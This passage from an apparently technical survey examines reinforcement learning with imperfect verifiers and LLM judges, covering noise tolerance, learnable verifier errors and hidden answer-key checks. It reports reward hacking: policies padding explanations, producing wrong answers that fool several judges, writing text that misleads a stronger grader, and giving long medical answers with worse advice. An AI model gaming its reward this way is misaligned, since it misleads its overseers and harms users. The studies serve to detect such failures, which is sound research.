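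dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, w falls toward zero, and if J is negative, it rises toward one. In this model, as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

If the verifier never rejects a right answer, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so halving the remaining errors takes about 1.41 times as much training. If it sometimes rejects right answers, w shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so halving the errors takes twice as much training.

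Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, the model scored 20.8 with an error-free verifier. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong answers. The formula may explain the difference. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts few of them has a smaller σ, so J/σ is larger.

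### Random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. During training, they inverted all the unit-test results for each group of responses with probability p. They then scored the model on 90 other problems using the correct results.

The untrained model scored 48.7%, and training without errors raised its score to about 89%. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the error-free result. It fell by 1.4 points at 25%, by 2.0 points at 30%, and substantially at 40% and above. These figures don't establish a safe level of error, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

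Inverting a group's rewards reverses all its advantages. If A is a response's correct advantage, its expected advantage is therefore

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, so the average update is weaker but points in the right direction.

Inverting the rewards of individual responses seems to do more damage than inverting those of whole groups. Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 86.3% when they inverted 10% of responses separately and 88.3% when they inverted 10% of groups, though the first figure comes from only two runs. Groups in which every response is right may explain part of the difference. Inverting the whole group leaves its rewards equal, so the group doesn't change the model. But if each of eight right responses has a 10% chance of inversion, 57% of these groups end up with unequal rewards. If one response is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and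 the others get +0.38, although all eight are equally good. These errors average out over many groups, but they add noise to training.

The reward in these experiments always carried some information, because Plesner and colleagues left one part uncorrupted, a penalty for failing to provide a block of code. Early responses often ran out of space before finishing, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

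A mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi describe provides a better comparison. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. Training failed when 50% were inverted, where J is zero. This is good evidence that the weak signal at 40% caused the improvement. But not every model tolerates this much error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, even though J was still 0.4.

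The evidence from science questions is weaker. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GPQA and tested it on 198 other questions from the same collection. The best score was 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training without errors and 60.3% with 30% of groups inverted. They ran each setting only once and had no random-reward control. The similar scores could mean that the model tolerated the errors, or that much of its gain didn't depend on the reward's content.

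They also had language models predict the result of each unit test instead of running the code. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1%, while the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. Each judge recognised more than 90% of the right results in the answers of the policy it trained, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. With only one run per judge, the comparison can't show which kind of error caused the difference.

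### Errors that the policy can learn

If a judge's errors are consistent, the policy can earn more by choosing the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts. It can't do this when the errors are random, because every wrong answer then has the same chance of a reward. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of right answers and, at first, 20% of wrong ones. One makes its errors at random, while the other accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a certain phrase.

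| | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer with the phrase | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer without it | 0.2 | 0 |
| J when a fifth of wrong answers contain the phrase | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| J when all wrong answers contain it | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The judges look equally good before training, but the second one rewards a wrong answer with the phrase more than a right answer. As the policy learns to use the phrase, that judge's J falls below zero.

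Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors by adding them to an exact checker. They used the checker to train OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at around 20% accuracy and reached roughly 90% when trained with the unaltered checker.

When the checker made random errors or consistently rejected right answers, the models mostly just learned more slowly. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

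Consistently accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm. When the checker accepted numbers close to the right one, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. This left the model little difference between responses to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy also levelled off when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", at 64.3% compared with 85.6% for the unaltered checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

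The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. With "Certainly", the model usually added the word to otherwise sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

A* is the advantage a response would have with a perfect verifier. C is negative if responses with the trigger are usually worse than the rest of their group. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to disappear. C depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often on competition problems when it wrote code, so "python" would probably start with a positive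 C for that model on those problems.

Training can go worse with a checker that has a lower error rate. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted numbers close to the right one and changed it to accept close wrong numbers on only one side, either above or below. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so its J was higher, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided error probably pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

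Using a reliable checker at every tenth step mostly prevented plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These were artificial errors on a simple task, and real judges may have several interacting faults. The results still show why J is useful only if you remeasure it on the policy's own answers during training.

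### Model-based rewards that improved the policy

Dash and colleagues tested their method, Soft-RLVR, on instruction following, using a judge that had no reference answer. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist, and the judge saw the prompt, the response and one checklist question at a time.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (March 2025), Su, Yu and colleagues used a judge that did see a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on college exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. The judge compared the last line of each response with an expert's answer, and the reward was the probability it gave to a match. They published a revised version at the ACL 2026 conference.

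| | Dash and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test | IFEval | 6,000 exam questions |
| Judge saw a reference answer | no | yes |
| Untrained policy | 73.9 | 15.0 |
| Best policy trained on a checklist or probability reward | 85.0 | 31.2 |
| Policy trained on a rule-based reward | 88.9 | 24.2 |
| Policy trained on a weak judge | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| Random or shuffled control | none | none |

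Soft-RLVR achieved 74% of the gain from the rule-based reward, even though the rule-based reward used the same kind of checks as the test. The weak judge was a copy of the untrained policy. After 200 steps with the same checklists and optimiser, it had produced no improvement, while the strongest judge had raised the score to 84.0%. This makes it less likely that the optimiser alone produced the gain, but the comparison can't replace a shuffled control, because a weak judge may give most responses in a group the same score and so cause fewer updates.

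Dash and colleagues also measured their judges against the rule-based checks. When the larger judge gave a single verdict on the whole response, it accepted 55% of the responses that passed the checks and 29% of those that failed, a J of only 0.26. Training on these verdicts still raised IFEval to 85.6%, slightly more than the checklist did. This may be partly because the judge also considered whether the content met the request. It could reject a response for a good reason that the rules ignored, and J would count this as an error.

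By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse. A judge with 81% accuracy on both right and wrong answers has a J of 0.62. So no single minimum J separates useful judges from harmful ones across studies.

In the test by Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the exam answers and labelled the training data for the 7-billion-parameter judge that produced the best result, so the grader and the judge could share errors. The grader agreed with human graders on 93% of 500 answers, so shared errors probably don't explain the 16-point gain, but they could explain part of the 7-point lead over the rule-based reward.

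Su and colleagues also tested policies on outside benchmarks, where the trained judge's lead over the rule-based reward was smaller. The rule-based reward raised the average on five mathematics tests from 38.9% to 49.6%, and the trained judge raised it to 50.6%. On three general tests, the average rose from 26.8% to 31.7% with the rule-based reward and to 34.0% with the trained judge. The mathematics gain is weak evidence for either reward without a random-reward control, since Wu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by almost 17 points with random rewards.

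The trained judge's advantage over rules also largely disappeared on a model from another family. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 10.6% on the exam questions after training with the judge, compared with 9.8% after training with the rule-based reward. On school mathematics, the judge led to a lower score than the rules, at 40.6% against 49.3%.

### Lucky guesses under exact checks

Rule-based checkers can be less accurate than judges when answers vary in form. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, so their J was at most 0.58. This may help explain why the judge did better than the rule on the college exams.

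Rules also accept answers that are right for the wrong reasons. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that an exact check gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer reached by reasoning. With k options, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/k. If a policy reasons its way to the answer with probability s and otherwise guesses, the share of its rewards that reasoning earns is

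s / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With four options and s = 0.2, that share is one half. As a test of sound reasoning, the exact check accepts 25% of guesses, so its J is at most 0.75. Sound reasoning still receives a higher reward on average than guessing. But on questions where the policy can only guess, 99% of groups of 16 contain both right and wrong answers, so nearly every group produces an update that carries no information about the quality of the reasoning. If only one guess in such a group is right, it also gets a very large advantage, as in the earlier example of one reward among 16 responses.

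The problem is smaller in ordinary mathematics. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in a standard training set as having answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. But their estimates of how often a guess would succeed imply that random guessing would solve only about 1.5% of the whole set.

They proposed a version of GRPO that doesn't give rare successes extra weight. On a very small Qwen model, it raised the average score on four tests with limited answer choices from 38.5% to 43.1% and hardly changed the average on four open-answer tests. This fits their account, but DAPO, an existing GRPO variant that doesn't target guessing, reached 42.8% on the same limited-choice tests.

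## What happens when judge-trained models are checked against a hidden answer key?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models on scores from small reward models. Those scores kept rising after the scores from a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, had begun to fall. Several newer experiments replace the larger model with a hidden anchor, a deterministic check that measures the results of training but plays no part in it. The anchor can show whether a policy with rising judge scores is also getting better at the task, at least where a program can determine what is right.

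### A task with an exact true score

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can score both a decision and the reasons for it. An automated gate follows a list of rules to allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. There are 124,416 possible cases, each described by ten features, including the user's role and the email's destination. The model being trained reads the case, the rules and the gate's decision, then explains the decision in a few sentences.

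Since the program can run the gate on every possible case, it can find each smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose that three features settle a case and the other seven are irrelevant. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1. One that cites them along with five irrelevant features has a recall of 1, because it leaves out nothing that matters, but a precision of only 3/8. The true score combines the two:

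F₁ = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.375 × 1) / 1.375 ≈ 0.55

where P is precision and R is recall. The program also deducts points for excessive length or a wrong statement of the decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven worse verifiers:

- The outcome-only verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision.
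- The recall-only verifier rewards relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones.
- The noisy verifier misreads, with a fixed probability, whether the explanation cites each feature.
- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
- The stale verifier uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing.
- In the LLM judge, a language model instead of a program decides which features the explanation cites.

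Selection error, measured before any training, is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The outcome-only verifier's selection error was 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency verifier's was 0.208, because an explanation that cites every feature always passes.

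For a pass-or-fail verifier, selection error is closely related to J. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, it prefers a wrong answer to a right one with probability ab and ties with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Its selection error is therefore

ab + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = (a + b)/2 = (1 − J)/2

The judge in the earlier example, with a J of 0.6, has a selection error of 0.20, about the same as the sufficiency verifier.

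### Padding, starvation, dilution and no harm

Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations, then trained it for 150 steps on each verifier's scores. The exact program scored every rollout without affecting the training. On 96 cases from gates outside the training set, the starting model had a true score of 0.731. Two runs with the exact score as the reward raised this to 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871.

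The table shows the results for the other verifiers. The selection errors come from a second audit, which used cases from the training gates and also covered the LLM judge. Where a cell has two scores, they come from different seeds.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | padding |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | 0.692 | padding |
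| Outcome-only | 0.453 | 0.714 | starvation |
| Noisy, 5% misread | 0.080 | 0.821 | slight dilution |
| Noisy, 15% misread | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | dilution |
| Noisy, 30% misread | 0.351 | 0.641 | dilution |
| Coarse | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | little or no harm |
| Stale | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | no clear harm |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | no clear harm |

The policy trained with the sufficiency verifier learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the verifier's score for the held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations cited more features but contained slightly fewer words, so a length check would have missed the problem.

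The outcome-only verifier soon gave every rollout the maximum score. Because the scores didn't differ, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, which Arunkumar and colleagues call starvation. The policy learned almost nothing even though the reward curve stayed at its maximum.

Noise did more harm here than in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, where moderate random errors hardly affected the final score. With 15% of features misread, the policy ended below its starting score. One reason may be that a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. Such errors can also change which explanation scores higher on average, whereas inverting a fixed share of rewards only weakens the average update. The optimiser also mattered, as the true score collapsed to 0.083 under the same noise in an earlier set-up without gradient clipping, which limits the size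 of each update.

The LLM judge did as well as the exact reward, within the variation between seeds. This is good evidence that a model-based reward can carry a real signal. Repeated updates alone probably don't explain the gain, because the run with 30% noise updated at every step and got worse. But the judge only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from them. Identifying cited features is much easier to get right than rating an essay. Arunkumar and colleagues also ran this experiment only once.

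### The size of the damage did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for damage, meaning how far a run's true score ended below the exact reward's average of 0.871:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that produced an update. The best-fitting β was 1.81 for verifiers that overestimate quality and 0.77 for those that underestimate it. The paper concludes that overestimates are more dangerous.

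That conclusion depends on the adjustment for skipped steps. The sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15% noise had similar selection errors and did almost the same average damage (0.22 and 0.21), though the sufficiency runs took fewer updates. A developer would have noticed a bigger difference between their reward curves, because the noisy verifier's scores were below the true ones and the sufficiency verifier's were nearly perfect.

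The formula's constants also did not hold for new software and models. In ten further comparisons, the sufficiency verifier always did some damage, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors, but it ranged only from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable weights did not explain the gap. In one case, more fine-tuning of the starting model beforehand increased the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. Selection error therefore seems useful for spotting a dangerous verifier, but not for predicting how much damage it will do.

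On other data, padding could go unnoticed even in the true score. On 80 cases from real access-control policies, the padded model had the highest F₁ of all the versions, because citing nearly everything raised recall by more than it lowered precision. The problem was visible only when precision and recall were reported separately.

### Wrong answers that convince several judges

In mathematics, the answer key can serve as the hidden anchor. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school-level problems from GSM8K and grade its own answers without seeing the key. Training then made the answers it accepted more probable than those it rejected. On average over three seeds, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

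In the run that Zhou analysed most closely, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start of training and 91% at the end, and its J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The judge did not become more lenient in a matched run that rewarded exact matches with the answer key, which is strong evidence that training on the judge's reward caused the increase. Accuracy stayed flat in the judge-trained run, but this is weaker evidence against the judge because even the exact-match reward raised accuracy by only 3 points.

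The size of the gap also depends on an unusual feature of the experiment. Zhou made the policy answer with very little reasoning in order to keep its accuracy low. The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the policy could reason at length and started with 84% of its answers right, the gap was only 8.6 points. The result is therefore most relevant to problems that a policy usually gets wrong. Even on those problems, inflation appeared in only three of five seeds with a Gemma policy.

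The policy's wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the seed with the mildest result for the panel. Over three seeds, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Answers tailored to one judge also became more convincing to the others, which should not have happened if the judges' errors were independent.

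Policies that write out their reasoning can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen policies on GSM8K in 12 combinations with different judges. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. For the larger policy, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the results varied with the reward:

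| Reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 150 steps | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 61% | 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 61% | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 61% | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 61% | 65% | not applicable |

On a larger test of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised this policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the policy could have improved more than it did with the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the key. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored right answers above wrong ones about 87% of the time for the larger policy, a selection error of 0.13. This is close to the 0.09 of the harmless judge in the explanation task, yet training on the 7-billion-parameter judge's scores produced no clear gain. A low selection error before training therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy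 will improve.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that judges able to solve the problems themselves accept far fewer wrong answers if they must write down their own answer before making the comparison. A judge told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write its answer down first, that share fell to 1.2%, although the policy's answer was visible both times.

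A judge whose own answer doesn't depend on the policy's accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge gets such problems wrong, which here was 7% of the time. The observed acceptance rate of 71.9% is far above that, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge even when it was told to recompute the answer.

Committing first effectively makes the judge produce its own answer key. This works only if the key is usually right, as it was for Qwen3-4B, which solved 93% of the problems on its own. In a programming test, Zhou let judges choose among 16 programs and compared how often each judge accepted its chosen program with how often that program passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge,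 whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The method also needs an answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet apply to essays. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as a training reward. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the reward prevented score inflation but didn't teach the policy much.

### An outside judge that was also fooled

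When there is no answer key, researchers often use a stronger model instead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the stronger model. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its 0-to-9 scores, then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Most policies trained with them eventually earned close to 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the stronger judge fell. A larger training judge generally delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the stronger judge solved the problem.

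Other small judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. When policies were trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of these judges, the stronger judge's scores rose along with the training reward, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it consistently failed to do what the user had asked and instead wrote text that misled the grader. They revised the stronger judge's instructions several times, but this did not stop the problem.

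The same policy also deceived a GPT-4.1 judge on a public benchmark, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. It won about 90% of its comparisons with a baseline model and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies did much worse there.

Testing the small judges on existing answers would not have predicted these results. Agreement with the stronger judge, where 1 is perfect, was 0.897 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but did not reason, and 0.893 for an 8-billion-parameter judge that did reason. Yet the stronger judge's scores fell for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge and rose for those trained with the reasoning judge.

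This may be because the reasoning judges had learned from the stronger judge's written reasoning and picked up its weaknesses as well as its standards. Policies trained with reasoning judges that never saw that reasoning did not score well with the stronger judge. An evaluator that helped create the training judge is therefore a poor outside check.

### Medical answers that cover more and advise worse

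In medicine, physicians can write down what a good answer must do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores models on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage uses detailed criteria for each conversation, which are similar to the checklists used in training. Appropriateness uses 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

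The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with the usual weighted sum of satisfied criteria as the reward. The table gives averages over three seeds for this reward and several variations.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
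| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating based on the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with explicit reasons to fail | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. Answers became about four times as long and sometimes buried the most important advice. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

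The weighted sum rewarded this behaviour. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Giving credit only for complete groups, without changing any criterion, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

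No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Fine-tuning on example answers from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 66.3, so the RubricHub material probably didn't cause the drop. Rubric rewards don't always lower appropriateness, since it rose by 16 points in a similar experiment on writing.

Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether answers met them. On a separate set of answers, its agreement with physicians was 0.62, and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.65. It also preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided comparisons when it saw no rubric, and a judge from another company did so in 94%, so the advice probably did get worse. The RubricHub model's score of 69.3 on HealthBench can't establish that its advice was more appropriate, because HealthBench measures coverage.

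### A loss that overall accuracy hides

Even with a reliable answer key, researchers can miss serious damage if they look only at the average. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before, even though none of these questions was in the training set. It still knew most of them, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

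To test the cause, the researchers copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Accepting all 12 led the model to refuse 5% of the former capitals on new questions, compared with 90% when all 12 were rejected.

Yue and Vance also trained models on the answer key with random rejections added, so that these models said "I don't know" as often as the judge-trained ones. This separated the effect of which answers the judge rejected from the effect of strictness. With random rejections, Llama lost 50% of the former capitals it knew, about half as many as it lost with the strict judge. Across all question types, the judge-trained models refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions and the comparison models 26.6, so the judge's greater effect on former capitals was visible only when Yue and Vance sorted the questions by type.

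Majority votes also worked well here. A model rewarded for matching the majority of the answers it gave before training, and for abstaining when those answers disagreed, scored on average within 0.2 points of one rewarded using the answer key.

### What a shuffled reward would have shown

None of these studies trained a model on a judge's shuffled scores, but their results suggest that such a run would have exposed starvation, where scores vary too little for the model to learn from them. The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every response the same score, so shuffling would have changed almost nothing, and the runs on real and shuffled scores would have ended at about the same level. Counting the steps without an update reveals the same problem without an extra run.

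A control run with shuffled scores would not have exposed a judge that was informative but wrong. Zhou's policy learned from the judge's scores which wrong answers would pass. It couldn't have learned this from shuffled scores, so the judge's acceptance rate would probably have stayed much closer to 72% than to 94%. The real reward would have easily beaten the control on acceptance rate, even though the policy had only learned to produce answers the judge would accept.

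| Problem | Would the judge's score, compared with a shuffled run, expose it? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations padded with irrelevant features | no | exact scoring of the reasons |
| Wrong answers that convince judges | no | the answer key |
| Answers that mislead a stronger judge | no | people reading the answers |
| Long medical answers with poor advice | no | separate criteria from physicians |

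Hidden checks can't show what caused a gain. In Wang's experiment, the larger policy's accuracy on its training rollouts rose from 51% to a peak of 74% with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and from 52% to 75% with the answer key. Most of the early rise came from the policy sampling its most probable answers more consistently, since accuracy hardly changed when it always chose the most probable next token. The judge's scores may have been as effective as the key's in producing that consistency, or the optimiser may have produced it whatever the scores were. Only a run with random or shuffled rewards could distinguish between these explanations.

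## How can a reward be tested where there is no answer key?

Where no program can check the answers, researchers can still test whether a judge gives the same verdict when it scores the same answer again, what its scores depend on, and whether other judges or people find the same improvement. A judge that is consistently wrong can pass several of these tests, so at least one test has to involve people who know the subject.

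### Judging the same answer several times

A judge model can grade the same answer differently each time, because language models sample their words at random. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had three recent models each grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times for 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%.

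Judging each answer once can't reveal this. Suppose a judge decides whether four answers meet a criterion and says yes to two of them. It may have recognised a real difference, or it may as well have tossed a coin each time. Over five readings, a judge that recognises a difference might return 5, 5, 0 and 0 yes verdicts, while a coin-tossing judge might return 3, 2, 3 and 2. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, then stable differences between answers account for this share of the variation in the average of K verdicts:

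ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.2, the share is 20% for one verdict and 56% for five, so a policy trained on single verdicts would learn mostly from noise.

Yin and colleagues judged 16 answers per prompt five times on every criterion. They always kept the most heavily weighted criteria. They dropped any other criterion for all 16 answers unless there was at least a 55% probability that stable differences between the answers made up half or more of the variation in its scores. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 46.2% on held-out HealthBench conversations after training on all criteria, 49.7% after training with the filter, and 43.1% after training with the same share of criteria removed at random.

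The choice of criteria therefore seems to matter. But the random version left out the same criteria for a prompt throughout training, while the filter chose again for each group. This may exaggerate the difference between them. The result also depends on the threshold. At 40% the filter gained only half a point, and at 70% the model did worse than without a filter.

The same model gave the training rewards and graded these tests, so a blind comparison by experts is better evidence. The experts preferred the filtered policy's answer on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the unfiltered policy's answer on 9.

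Another of the paper's results is harder to interpret. On finance and law tasks, the share of verdicts that contradicted the experts fell from 28% without the filter to 2% with it. The filter discarded about 15% of verdicts, so it alone could account for at most 15 points of that 26-point fall. The experts used different labels for the two versions, which may explain some of the rest.

Repeated judging also can't detect a consistent mistake, such as always preferring longer answers. When Yin and colleagues made their judge always choose its most probable words, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

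### Changing what the judge reads

A researcher can find out what a score depends on by changing one part of the input and seeing how the result changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four open reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed the question, replaced it with a different one or cut steps from the solution, then had each reward model choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

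| Model that wrote the solutions, and reward model | One solution, no choice | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama model scoring outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama model scoring steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |

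Removing the question did little harm, but with the wrong question, three of the four reward models lost all or nearly all of their benefit (last column). Their scores must therefore depend on the question, which doesn't fit well with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent in itself. A full solution usually reveals what the question was, so deleting the question removes little information and replacing it is the better test.

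For open-ended tasks, a team could test the reward with edits like those in the HealthBench experiment described earlier, such as pairing an answer with another patient's question, deleting its main recommendation or adding an irrelevant item. With GRPO, the team would mainly need to check whether an edit changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

These tests cover only the faults that someone thought to try. The edited answers may also look unlike anything the policy writes, so the judge may be reacting to their oddness rather than to the fault.

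### Training with a different judge

Even when the rubrics stay the same, the result of training can depend heavily on the judge. *Judging the Judges* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges, one at a time. The trained policies scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model. The 4.3-point gap between the best and worst policies was about as large as the 3.9-point gain the worst one made over the untrained model.

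Because GPT-4o-mini graded that test and was also one of the five judges, GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same answers too. The table includes GPT-4o as a sixth judge and a policy trained on two judges together.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
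| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The policies trained with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini looked equally good in the original grading, but not when GLM graded them. Under GLM, the two policies trained only with OpenAI judges lost 3 and 5 points, more than any other policy trained with one judge. Part of their original score therefore probably came from features that OpenAI models in particular reward.

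Training with another judge, gpt-oss-120b, seems mainly to have made the policy write long answers. That policy scored 32.2% when it had room for them. On a subset of the test with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 97% of its answers hit the limit and it scored 20.8%, lower than the untrained model.

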